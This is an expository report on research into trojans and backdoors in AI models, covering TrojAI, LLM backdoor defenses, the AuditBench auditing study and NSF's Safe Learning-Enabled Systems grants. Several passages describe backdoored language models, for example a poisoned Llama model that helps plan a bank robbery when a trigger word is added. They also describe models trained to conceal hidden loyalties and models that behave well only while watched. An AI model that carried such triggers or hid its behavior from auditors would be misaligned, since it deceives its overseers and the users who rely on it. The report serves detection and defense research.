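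Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* that the attacker's method also affects which features carry the trojan. They compared attacks that put the trigger on mislabeled examples with attacks that put it only on examples whose correct label was already the one the attacker wanted. For each attack, they ran a clean and a poisoned model with and without the trigger, then examined the 60 features that contributed most to the wrong answer. One test used a Gemma model that classified news stories, with a rare word as the trigger. When the attack used false labels, 35 of the 60 features were active mainly when the poisoned model received the trigger, compared with only 10 when the labels were correct. With correct labels, more of the trojan's effect ran through features that the model also used for ordinary work.

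This may explain why some defenses work against only one kind of attack. In tests on a Llama model, a defense called CRoW reduced the average attack success rate to 15.6 percent for attacks with false labels but left it near 90 percent for those with correct labels. Another defense, RepGuard, did almost the opposite. When Zeng and colleagues reset the suspicious features to normal values while the model ran, the rate fell to at most 10.8 percent in most settings with false labels and 15.4 percent in most with correct ones. Those rates are far lower than in TrojAI's language-model contest, but Zeng and colleagues needed both the trigger and a clean counterpart of the model to identify the features. TrojAI's teams had neither.

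Antoun and colleagues also trained the autoencoders on text without any triggers, to approximate an inspector who suspects a trojan but doesn't know the trigger. Some of the resulting features could still make the larger model switch to French on 91 percent of ordinary prompts, or to German on 93 percent. A model that knows French may well have such a feature without a trojan, so finding it would be weak evidence of one. The researchers concluded that tracing the path from trigger to behavior still requires comparisons with triggered text.

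*AuditBench* tests how well inspection works when the inspector doesn't know which behavior to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 unwanted behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to admit the behavior when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models with various tools. The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the suspect model, which is closer to black-box testing than to reading internals.

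That result may not carry over to trojans, which stay hidden until someone enters the trigger, whereas a model that flatters its users may do so in many conversations. Both lines of work show, though, that an inspection tool's score on planted behaviors depends partly on how the testers planted them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that success depended heavily on training, and that models were easier to audit when they had learned their behavior from synthetic documents than when they had learned it from demonstrations. TrojAI's probes were similarly sensitive to where the planted reply had appeared in training.

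### Turning a recovered trigger into a picture

Trigger inversion does start without the trigger, but what it finds may look like colored noise. A person who can't recognize the pattern will struggle to judge whether it is a trojan or to keep it out of the model's inputs. The Software Engineering Institute's method for this problem, Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD), has three steps:

1. *Estimate the trigger.* A search adjusts a patch until it makes the model choose the target class. It favors smooth areas and strong contrast, and it penalizes resemblance to the target class. Otherwise a search for a trigger that turns wolves into geese might simply draw a goose.
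2. *Describe it.* A model that connects images with text writes a short caption for the patch.
3. *Redraw it.* An image generator uses the patch and the caption to produce something closer to a natural picture.

The institute entered FEUD in a competition at a 2024 conference on trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which used one image classifier with 16 trojans. For 12 of them, the organizers showed the entrants' pictures or captions to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The benchmark came from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), where the best individual method helped people find the right trigger 49 percent of the time.

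FEUD had the second-highest average among the entrants. The table gives the share of people who recognized each trigger from FEUD's pictures, with averages calculated from those shares.

| Kind of trigger | Share who recognized it | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted on the image | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Style of the whole image | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |
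| Ordinary object in the scene | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |

The average across all 12 triggers is 45 percent, a little below the earlier record, which another entry in the competition broke. On styles, people did exactly as well as they would have by guessing. For the jaguar style, whose target class was a breed of dog, FEUD's caption described a dog standing in grass, so the search had apparently found the target instead of the trigger. Most other entrants also did poorly on styles. Reese and colleagues write that FEUD struggled with everything except patches because its developers had designed it mainly for patches. Their results don't quite fit this explanation, since people recognized three of the four ordinary objects about as easily as the best patches.

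Entrants also had to name the triggers of four secret trojans. FEUD's developers correctly identified the spoon, the chair and the potted plant but mistook the carrot for a basket. Two other entries had all four right. Casper and colleagues thought FEUD's pictures were the most realistic in the competition.

An inspector would have a harder task than the people in this test, who chose from eight options that included the right answer. FEUD also needs a target class to start from, so an inspector who didn't know the target would have to repeat the process for many classes. A realistic picture could also mislead, because the image generator makes whatever it receives look more natural, and it might receive an adversarial patch found in a clean model.

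### How common natural trojans were

Researchers at Johns Hopkins wanted to know whether natural trojans, the accidental weaknesses of clean models, explained the detectors' false alarms. They began with clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors for the round had wrongly flagged as trojaned. In most of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean models. Across all 12, they totaled 126 of 1,730, or about 7 percent.

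These figures don't show how common natural trojans are, because the 126 models were only candidates. The researchers didn't establish that any of them had a weakness an attacker could exploit. A detector may misjudge a clean model for other reasons, such as having been trained on few similar models.

The team then looked for training settings that the candidates shared. For each setting, they compared the candidates with 10,000 random groups of clean models from the same round. In some rounds, candidates had often undergone a stronger form of adversarial training than other clean models. The evaluators had introduced this training in Round 3 to reduce false alarms, but it may also have caused some. In Round 5, half of the candidates were trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of the 11 datasets used. But no pattern held in every round, and many clean models with the same settings did not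 cause false alarms.

A more direct test used the traffic sign classifiers from Round 11. The researchers searched each model for a patch that changed its answer, then measured how often the patch worked on other images. They tried three patch sizes, on the sign and in the background, and repeated the search five times per model. Large patches fooled most models, whether clean or trojaned. A large background patch could act as a second sign that the model responded to instead of the real one. Small patches covering 5 to 15 percent of the sign were the best comparison with planted triggers.

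Small patches on the sign worked on more than 80 percent of images only in trojaned models, and many of these patches were rediscoveries of the planted trojan. When the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73 percent of these patches changed the model's answer to the same wrong class as the trigger did. After the researchers set aside patches that overlapped with a planted trojan, results for clean and trojaned models were similar. None of the remaining small patches worked on more than 80 percent of images, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

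The patch's content also mattered. Small patches of random noise or of an unfamiliar sign almost always had success rates below 10 percent, so covering part of the sign was usually not enough to change the model's answer. Plain black patches sometimes did better, but never as well as the patches found by the search.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans did not appear to distort the contest's scores. But Round 11 is a poor basis for a conclusion about the whole program, because only one of its 108 clean models was a candidate. In Rounds 1 and 5 the share was 14 percent, so a similar test there would reveal more about the cause of false alarms. In their closing chapter, they write that TrojAI overcame the problem with statistical techniques and patch attacks. In the chapter on natural trojans, however, they leave to future research whether the candidates had real weaknesses and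 whether these caused the false alarms.

The Round 11 results help an inspector somewhat in telling sabotage from poor training. A small patch that works nearly every time is more likely to be a planted trigger. One that works half the time is ambiguous, because an attacker can also plant a trojan that works only that often. Whether the flaw was planted may matter more to someone investigating the vendor than to someone deciding whether to use the model.

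### Weaknesses that aren't patches

Natural trojans can also involve ordinary features of a scene. Reese and colleagues describe a model that labels buildings in aerial pictures and has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. A military could exploit this by building a soccer field on its base. A search for patches would not find such a weakness, so the Johns Hopkins team looked for conditions that changed a model's error rate but not the correct answer.

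They tested this on a model that sorted satellite images into about 60 categories with 67 percent accuracy. The images came with the time of day, month, cloud cover and map zone. For each category, the researchers split the images in two, for instance by whether the satellite took them between 8 and 9 in the morning, and calculated

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates in the two groups, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of images, and *q* is the error rate for both groups combined. A large positive or negative *z* means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the difference isn't necessarily large, because *z* also depends on the number of images. Error rates of 30 and 20 percent give a *z* of 5.2 with 1,000 images in each group, but only 1.6 with 100 in each.

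For military facilities, *z* was −14.3 for the hour from 8 to 9 and −15.5 for a band of five map zones. The researchers tried many ways of splitting the images and reported the most extreme result, which exaggerates such scores, though probably not enough to explain values this large. Their assumption that an image's time, place and weather are unrelated is a bigger problem. If satellites photographed certain regions mostly in the morning, the apparent effect of the hour might really be an effect of the place. To exploit the weakness, an adversary would need to know which of the two to change.

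The team proposed using the highest such score to measure a model's natural vulnerability and then checking whether detectors raise more false alarms on models with high scores, but hadn't yet done so.

### The study of language models

TrojAI learned even less about natural trojans in language models. The final report has a section under that title, but its experiments deal only with trojans planted deliberately. They measure attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it processes the next one. The researchers hoped this would prepare for a similar study of natural trojans, on which they found very little earlier research.

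One experiment used a Llama model from another 2024 competition. Its trainers had poisoned the human feedback that teaches a model which answers people prefer. The model refused to help with robbing a bank, but agreed enthusiastically when the made-up word "CalatheaOrnata" followed the question. It gave the trigger considerable attention while producing this answer. That is weak evidence of how the trojan worked, because the researchers examined only one question and had no clean version of the model for comparison. The trigger also consisted of seven tokens, and the researchers say that adding up the attention to a word's tokens makes the word look more important.

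A second experiment had better controls. The researchers compared a clean Gemma model with two versions trained to answer condescendingly when a prompt contained a trigger word, "thick" for one and "seriously" for the other. Each trojaned model paid more attention to its own trigger than the clean model or the other trojaned model did. This suggests that the planted training, not the word itself, caused the extra attention. But the experiment used only five prompts per trigger, and the researchers knew in advance which word to look at. They wouldn't know this for an accidental weakness, so the method can't yet show whether language models have natural trojans, or how many.

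## 2022–2023: how NSF and a philanthropy set up Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

TrojAI had been running for about two years when NSF began negotiating its own program on failures that ordinary tests miss. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, announced the program in February 2023 in a short post, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers. He wrote that the call for proposals came "after a year of negotiation". He thanked Open Philanthropy for paying for part of the program and called its support "essential to creating this opportunity".

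### Who started the talks

If Hendrycks meant a full year, the talks began around February 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months later, so public excitement and alarm about it can't have prompted the talks, though they may have helped the call win approval. Hendrycks doesn't say who negotiated or who approached whom, and neither does NSF in the call or Open Philanthropy on its grant page.

Michael Littman, who headed the NSF division most concerned with AI when the call appeared, probably didn't start the talks. Brown's computer science department, where he taught, announced his appointment at the end of May 2022 (Brown CS, 2022). *Man + Machine* (Baek, 2025), a profile in Brown's alumni magazine, describes him settling into his NSF office that July. He arrived early enough to influence the text, but according to Hendrycks, the negotiations had already been going on for several months.

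Other people were lobbying NSF in early 2022. The agency had asked the public to suggest topics for its Convergence Accelerator, which funds research on a few themes each year. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher with a grant from that program, urged AI safety researchers to submit separate but related suggestions by February 28. She believed a similar campaign had led NSF to choose disinformation as a theme for 2021, which brought $9 million in federal funding. *Action*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, passed on her appeal. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to humanity.

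Some readers of the post objected. One argued that private donors already had more money for AI safety than good applicants to give it to. He expected NSF's slow application process to attract mainly "existing academics in related fields" who would relabel their work as safety research. Another thought NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good. A supporter of the campaign accepted that NSF might waste some of the money but thought the chance of more good research was worth it.

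This campaign apparently did not produce SLES. A reader asked in the comments under the LessWrong copy of *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* whether the money came through the Convergence Accelerator. Someone replied that they were "pretty sure" it was another program, because NSF had not yet selected the Accelerator's topics. Dori-Hacohen had hoped that even an unsuccessful campaign would make NSF's program managers take AI safety more seriously. That could have helped SLES, but there's no direct evidence that it did.

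Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to research projects "aimed at finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems". It filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. It also recommended $309,441 for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study machine learning in safety-critical environments. According to the National Academies, the study committee was to describe how engineers build safety-critical systems, with and without machine learning, and identify the research still needed. Open Philanthropy was therefore interested in conventional safety engineering as well as the more speculative dangers of advanced AI.

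### Borrowed wording

The first sentence of NSF's call closely resembles the first sentence of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), released 17 months earlier. The paper proposes a four-part research agenda: making models withstand unusual events and attacks, monitoring them for hazards, giving them the right objectives, and reducing risks in the wider setting where people use them. The table compares some of the paper's wording with NSF's.

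| Subject | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | NSF, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Why safety matters now** | Systems are "rapidly increasing in size, are acquiring new capabilities" and increasingly "deployed in high-stakes settings" | Systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities, and are deployed in high-stakes settings" |
| **Limits of testing** | Developers train and test models "pointwise using specific cases", with "limited effectiveness" | Developers evaluate systems "pointwise with respect to a fixed test set", which gives "only limited assurance" |
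| **Surprises** | "unknown unknowns", "tail risks" | "unknown unknowns", "tail-risks" |
| **Skilled failures** | "competent errors" | "competently achieving unintended objectives" |
| **Looking inside models** | "discover unexpected model functionality" | "identify unexpected behavior" |

Engineers often speak of unknown unknowns and tail risks (rare but very damaging events), so those matches are weak evidence. The first row is much stronger, because both texts list the same three developments in the same order and in nearly the same words. "Pointwise" is also an unusual way to describe testing on individual examples. Whoever drafted the call had almost certainly read the paper or worked from notes by someone who had. That could have been Hendrycks, someone at Open Philanthropy, or an NSF official who liked the paper.

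NSF's drafters used only part of the paper's agenda. Hendrycks and colleagues begin their section on hidden functionality with backdoors. They call for better detectors and for a contest in which researchers act as both attackers and auditors, which is close to what TrojAI was already doing. They also worry about models that learn to behave well only while someone is watching, citing as precedents digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" under observation and Volkswagen cars built to cheat emissions tests. NSF's call doesn't mention backdoors or deliberate evasion of monitoring, and it omits the paper's proposals for teaching AI systems human values.

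Another part of the call draws less on the paper. NSF asked for precise specifications backed by "rigorous evidence", including mathematical proof where applicants could provide it. These terms come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that tries to prove that a system meets its specification. Hendrycks and colleagues mention certified robustness briefly, but mostly propose benchmarks, simulated environments and training methods. Hendrycks's post says the program is for "empirical" safety research, but the call is broader than that.

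### Money and control

NSF posted the call on February 27, 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. It split the planned $20 million evenly between two fiscal years. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and Synergy projects up to $1.5 million over four. For each deadline, NSF allowed for up to five Foundation grants and four Synergy grants. At the maximum amounts, those nine grants would cost $10 million, equal to one fiscal year's share.

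Open Philanthropy's $5 million was a quarter of the planned $20 million, assuming that it counted toward the total. The program was small for NSF, which spent more than $800 million on AI-related work in fiscal 2023, according to GovCIO Media. At $10 million a year, the program was a little over 1 percent of that. But it was a large sum for AI safety researchers. One LessWrong reader compared it with an estimate that worldwide spending on AI safety in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million.

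The philanthropies had little formal power over who received the money. Under the National Science Foundation's (NSF) published terms, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could "only observe the review process". They could read proposals, panel summaries and reviews with the reviewers' names removed, and they would receive the grantees' annual and final reports. NSF ran the review and made the awards. Employees of the two philanthropies could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. Grantees had to acknowledge both funders in their publications.

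These rules make the year before publication important for judging Open Philanthropy's influence. During the negotiations, the philanthropy could help decide what NSF would ask for, but once the call was out, it could only watch. Any influence it had on the call's scope would also have affected who applied, even without a vote on any award.

Three NSF divisions shared responsibility for the program. The four program directors named as contacts were Jie Yang in Littman's division, Anindya Banerjee and Pavithra Prabhakar in the division for computing and communication foundations, and David Corman in the division for computer and network systems. The division director considered their recommendations before NSF made an award.

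### What applicants had to show

NSF required every proposal to define safety in plain English and in precise terms, list the conditions under which the system would be safe, and explain how the researchers would check that it was. Each proposal also needed labeled sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and validation, and NSF returned any proposal that lacked one of them. For the larger grants, the researchers also had to experiment on an actual learning-enabled system.

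Suppose an applicant is building a delivery robot that uses a neural network to spot people. They might define safety as the robot never hitting a person. This is an end-to-end property because it concerns what the entire robot does, from its camera to its wheels. Showing that the network recognizes 99 percent of people would not be enough, because the robot might still hit someone it had recognized. The applicant would also have to state the conditions they assumed, such as good light and dry floors.

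NSF accepted statistical evidence as well as proof. If the robot has an accident on a share *p* of its trips, the chance that it completes 3,000 randomly chosen trips without one is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

This is less than 5 percent if *p* is above about 0.001. So after 3,000 simulated trips without an accident, the applicant could claim with 95 percent confidence that the robot has fewer than one accident per 1,000 trips. But the claim holds only if the simulated trips resemble the real ones. If the robot speeds up whenever it sees a yellow sticky note, and no simulated trip included one, the robot is dangerous even though the calculation is correct.

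The call partly addresses this problem. NSF acknowledged that proving safety for every possible input may be impossible. It asked for test data generated systematically from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" operating environments, and for better ways to monitor systems after deployment. More pessimistic tests help with rare accidents, such as a child running out from behind a truck, but much less with a trigger that an attacker chose to escape testing.

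Littman publicly explained the program in terms of systems that change after deployment. He told Federal News Network that NSF wanted software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt to the data that it's given". The outlet compared this aim to the safety principles that engineers use for bridges and airplanes, though unlike a bridge, which wears out, a learning system may get better or worse as it receives new data. In the interview, Littman described this as an unsolved problem and did not present the program as a response to risks from advanced AI, the heading under which Open Philanthropy had filed its grant. In FedScoop's *Q&A* with him, the reporter mentions that NSF was working with "effective altruism-affiliated philanthropies", but Littman doesn't discuss the partnership.

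An engineer worried about self-driving cars and a philanthropist worried about far more capable systems could both want better evidence that a model will behave as intended, so the two funders did not have to agree on which dangers mattered most. The call's breadth made cooperation easier, but it left NSF's reviewers to decide which of these concerns to fund research on.

### Internal logic and unintended objectives

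In the passage closest to trojan detection, NSF said that "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" might be needed "in some instances". The passage appears in the summary and the introduction, but not in the program description, where NSF listed the notions of safety it had in mind and mathematical techniques such as testing, simulation, program analysis and verification. Researchers could propose an interpretability project, but they still had to define a safety property and show that their method helped to establish it.

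Hendrycks gave the passage more prominence, quoting it first of three in his post as evidence that research on transparency was in scope. He was right, but someone who read only the post might have expected the program to include much more interpretability than NSF had asked for.

NSF classed both unjustified confidence in unfamiliar situations and "competently achieving unintended objectives" as "silent failures", as distinct from crashes and obvious errors. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. A test of whether it can complete a booking would not reveal the problem. A trojaned model can fail similarly, performing a task skillfully for a purpose its owner did not choose.

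The National Science Foundation gave no reason for excluding research on security against adversaries, which includes TrojAI's central problem. It may already have had other ways to fund such work, since Littman told Federal News Network that NSF had set up many programs for particular problems in "AI and computer security". Or it may have excluded the work because guarantees are harder to give against an intelligent opponent than against bad weather. Researchers could probably still plant a hidden behavior for research purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend doing so to check that inspection methods can find a known flaw, and such a test could be part of a project about accidental failures.

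NSF chose where to draw the line between safety and security, and other researchers draw it differently. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an NSF workshop that Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania, groups the participants' definitions of safety into three kinds. One concerns a system's state, such as whether a car is above the speed limit, another its resilience to adversaries, and the third the people who deal with the system. The organizers gave attacks and defenses their own working group, although they had called the workshop partly to bring together researchers funded under a program that excluded the subject.

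AI safety researchers disagreed about another exclusion. NSF would not fund work that improved safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. Hendrycks took this to exclude research with "high capabilities externalities", meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful as a side effect. A LessWrong reader objected that the rule was narrower and excluded projects that made a system safer just by making it less incompetent. On this reading, NSF might still fund a new interpretability tool that turned out to be more useful for building powerful models than for making them safe. The reader's interpretation is closer to the text, because the rule concerns how a project improves safety and sets no limit on its side effects.

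### Was SLES a product of the national plan?

The White House published its third national AI research plan in May 2023, about three months after NSF posted the call, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, five months later, in October. Neither document can be the reason NSF started the program. The order could have affected the second round of proposals, due in January 2024, but NSF had already set the rules for that round. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SLES had never depended on it.

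The 2019 plan is a more serious candidate, since it was in force throughout the negotiations and NSF staff knew it. A commenter on the *Action* post noticed that NSF's request for Convergence Accelerator topics linked to the plan, and was pleased that its strategy on safety and security covered wrongly specified goals, transparency and long-term safety. These subjects overlap with those of SLES almost as much as the 2021 paper's do, although the wording is much less similar.

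NSF cites no national AI strategy in the SLES program description, where one might expect it to use the plan to justify the program. In the section on how it reviews proposals, it refers to its own strategic plan for fiscal years 2022 to 2026, but only in general remarks about education, research and broader participation that are unrelated to AI. It also cites one executive order, which requires grantees to use American materials for construction. As with TrojAI, the missing reference to the AI plan is only weak evidence that the plan didn't influence SLES.

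According to Baek, Littman learned on his first day at NSF that he was co-chair of the government's working group on AI research and responsible for writing the national plan. He was therefore helping to prepare the plan's 2023 update while his division was preparing SLES. Ideas could easily have passed in either direction, so similar wording in the two documents would not show which came first. IARPA's director had much the same dual role in 2016.

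The government also issued a progress report on AI research for 2020 to 2024, well after SLES had made its first awards. Like TrojAI's listing in the 2019 plan, a listing in that report doesn't show that the strategy led to the program.

### Philanthropy and NSF's existing research

A stronger alternative to the philanthropic explanation is that SLES grew out of research NSF was already funding. Before its talks with Open Philanthropy began, the agency had programs on formal methods and on cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machines. Littman's division also had a core program, Robust Intelligence, which he told Federal News Network dealt with the power and limits of the main AI algorithms. NSF had the staff and academic contacts to start a program like SLES without outside help.

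*Science of Safe AI* supports this view, saying that the need for safe operation in autonomous systems for control and robotics "was the catalyst" for SLES. Most of the program's investigators had a background in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. Littman, Yang and Banerjee, who knew the program's history, took part in the workshop behind the report and could have corrected its account. But the workshop took place two years after the call, and its organizers described the program partly in terms of the researchers who had won the grants. A shared concern about robots also explains why NSF wanted such research, but not who proposed a joint program.

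The investigators' backgrounds partly support the commenter's 2022 prediction that NSF money would go to established academics in neighboring fields, but they don't show that those academics merely relabeled their work. Researchers who had spent years proving that controllers keep a machine within safe limits were well qualified for a program that demanded precise safety guarantees.

The main evidence that SLES would not have existed without Open Philanthropy is that Hendrycks called its support "essential." He was thanking the funder in public, so he had reasons to be generous, and he doesn't explain why the support was essential. NSF could have found another $5 million in an AI budget of over $800 million. The money may still have been decisive by giving officials a reason to choose this topic over others, especially if it came with a partner willing to negotiate for a year.

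People outside NSF probably pushed for a program on AI safety, a view supported by the timing of the talks, the grant and the borrowed opening sentence. NSF's staff probably fitted the program to fields they already knew, since it demanded specifications and proofs. Without Open Philanthropy, NSF would probably have continued to fund safer robots and verified controllers under its existing programs, but it would have been less likely to create a separate program with safety in its name and invite researchers to reverse-engineer learned models.

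## 2023–2026: what the NSF grants funded and what they have produced

NSF announced the first SLES awards on October 31, 2023. It funded 11 projects, about two more than planned, for $10.9 million. It did not give amounts for individual projects, but the call limited Synergy grants to $1.5 million and Foundation grants to $800,000. Two Synergy grants and nine Foundation grants could have totaled at most $10.2 million, so at least three of the 11 must have been Synergy grants.

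Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* gives one funding figure, $750,000 from October 2023 to September 2027. Two other universities share the project, so the figure may cover only Arizona State's part.

| Institutions, first round | Subject | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Algorithms that recognize data unlike their training data | Unfamiliar inputs |
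| Princeton | A supervisor that watches a robot or car and intervenes | Control and verification |
| Virginia Tech; UC Berkeley | Power systems in rare or unexpected conditions | Control and verification |
| Michigan; Arizona State; Ohio State | Reinforcement learning that considers the whole range of outcomes | Safe reinforcement learning |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning for robots that rely on perception | Safe reinforcement learning |
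| Harvard | Checks and fail-safes for generative AI | Language and generative models |
| Illinois; South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes and obstacles | Control and verification |
| Pennsylvania; UC Berkeley | Robots in unknown environments | Control and verification |
| Virginia | Rare but realistic scenarios that make driving software fail | Control and verification |
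| Nebraska–Lincoln; Augusta | Safety checks for whole autonomous systems | Control and verification |
| UCLA; Illinois | Safety constraints on models that generate sequences | Language and generative models |

### Counting the second round

The second round is harder to reconstruct. The fullest public list of grantees is the agenda for the February 2025 meeting at the University of Pennsylvania, posted on the ASSET Center's page *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. SLES investigators gave 21 short talks at the meeting. Eleven seem to come from ten of the first-round projects, since Nebraska and Augusta each presented part of their joint work. The other ten do not match any project on NSF's 2023 list.

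Six of those ten talks came from projects that other documents also tie to SLES. Two of these projects are at the University of Illinois. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang, and Adams's *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks* reports the same amount for Hanghang Tong and Jingrui He. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* lists $1,499,417 for its project, just under the Synergy limit. Daniel Brown of the University of Utah lists $439,425 on his CV.

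The other two projects have descriptions but no listed award amounts. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025) presents a project shared by Cornell and Georgia Tech. Each university has its own award number, but the two awards count as one project here. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems* (Lindemann, 2025) describes work on groups of agents, such as warehouse robots or self-driving cars, that have to operate safely together.

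| Institutions, second round | Subject | Main approach | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Robots that learn from demonstrations to help people who grow old at home | Safe reinforcement learning | $1,499,417 |
| Illinois (Zhao and Zhang) | Monitoring, improving and certifying foundation models | Language and generative models | $800,000 |
| Illinois (Tong and He) | Neural networks for connected data | Unfamiliar inputs | $800,000 |
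| Utah | Guarantees for systems that learn goals from people | Safe reinforcement learning | $439,425 |
| Cornell; Georgia Tech | Learning with and without a model of the system | Control and verification | – |
| Southern California | Groups of interacting agents | Control and verification | – |

The remaining four talks probably also covered work funded by second-round grants. Claire Tomlin of Berkeley spoke on certificates of safety, Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State on matching a system's behavior to human norms, Tianyi Zhang of Purdue on testing self-driving cars in near-collisions, and Xueru Zhang of Ohio State on the long-term safety of people and AI systems that influence each other. Tomlin's talk could instead have been about the 2023 project that Berkeley shares with Virginia Tech.

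SLES therefore funded at least 17 projects and perhaps 21. The four known second-round amounts add up to $3.5 million, bringing the documented total to $14.4 million of the planned $20 million. The actual total is higher because at least two more projects received money, and it could be checked in NSF's award database.

### How few projects look inside a model

The tables classify each project by the method its description emphasizes, regardless of the kind of machine involved. "Control and verification" includes testing and live supervision, and "safe reinforcement learning" includes learning from human demonstrations. Eight of the 17 confirmed projects belong to control and verification, four to safe reinforcement learning, three to language and generative models, and two to unfamiliar inputs. None uses inspection of a model's internals as its main approach.

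Some of these classifications are debatable. Virginia's project uses reinforcement learning to generate dangerous traffic scenarios, but it counts as verification because its aim is to test driving software. Princeton's supervisor monitors a robot's actions and could be grouped with Wisconsin's work on unfamiliar data. Moving either project would leave the last category empty.

A looser count includes any description that uses the word "interpretability" or a close relative such as "explainable", or that describes examining what a learned model computes internally. None of the 11 summaries that NSF published in 2023 qualifies, but they are only a sentence or two long, so the full proposals may have included some interpretability work. Among the second-round projects, the clear case is the one led by Zhao, who put a question mark after the subject when he raised it in his workshop talk.

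This fits the cautious wording about interpretability in NSF's call and the backgrounds of most grantees. Two years after the first call, *Science of Safe AI*, by the workshop's organizers, still listed as an open question what role interpretability can play in defending language models against attacks.

### Making robots safe through a feedback loop

The project of Nikolai Matni, George Pappas and Benjamin Recht deals with safety guarantees for controlled systems. In Mallon (2023), *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, Matni explains that "end-to-end" safety in this project means safety from a system's design to its deployment. In the delivery-robot example, the term meant safety from camera to wheels.

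In the design phase, the team deals with "known unknowns", conditions that engineers can anticipate even if they can't predict which will occur. A four-legged robot may have to cross dry, dusty or wet floors, for example. Matni describes two ways to prepare it. The designers can vary the training environments at random, a method known as domain randomization, or they can look for the worst environment they expect and train for that. If *J*(*K*, *θ*) is the cost of using controller *K* in environment *θ*, the first method chooses the *K* that minimizes

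the average of *J*(*K*, *θ*) over all *θ*,

and the second chooses the *K* that minimizes

the largest *J*(*K*, *θ*) over all *θ*.

Suppose that the robot can walk at three speeds and that these made-up costs combine lost time with the damage from falls:

| Speed | Dry | Dusty | Wet | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 1 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| **Medium** | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
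| **Slow** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A designer who tested the robot only on dry floors would choose the fast walk. Averaging over the three floors favors the medium speed, and planning for the worst floor favors the slow one. The answer also depends on which floors are listed, and neither calculation covers a floor left off the list, such as ice.

Ice is then an "unknown unknown", which the second phase is meant to handle. The deployed robot monitors itself for situations outside its training and tries to balance caution against learning more about them. The designers use the new data in the next version. Matni also wants a theory of "safety-rich data", because one slip on an oily patch may teach a robot more about falling than hours of walking on flat ground. With such a theory, the team could calculate how much data a system needs and what kind.

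GRASP Lab's *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* lists a mathematical guarantee on the design and deployment process among the project's intended results, but promises safety against unknown unknowns only "when possible". "I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni says in Mallon's article, provided that the robot eventually succeeds in its environment. A search-and-rescue team could reasonably accept such losses, but a car or medical device might hurt someone before the system succeeds.

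The team planned trials with a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue scenario, on unpredictable terrain and in changing weather, and possibly with small drones outdoors. Matni, Pappas and Recht (2025) presented the project at the workshop in *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, and Matni's talk there was titled "Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Controlling an Unknown System". "Sample efficient" means that a method needs relatively little data to do well. This is progress on how much data a designer must collect in the design phase, but it doesn't address whether a deployed robot can recognize ice.

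### Guarantees from probabilities

Several other projects express safety as a probability. The Nebraska–Augusta team is developing a language for stating requirements that unfold over time, such as "if a pedestrian appears, stop within two seconds and stay stopped until the pedestrian has left". According to the project's abstract on the funding website FindGrants, the work will provide both yes-or-no answers and numerical measures of safety. Suppose a car's stopping distance is equally likely to be any value from 8 to 12 meters, and a child steps out 11.5 meters ahead. The car fails a yes-or-no check because it might need more than 11.5 meters to stop. With a numerical measure, the chance of a collision is 12.5 percent, which an engineer can compare with the figure for another design.

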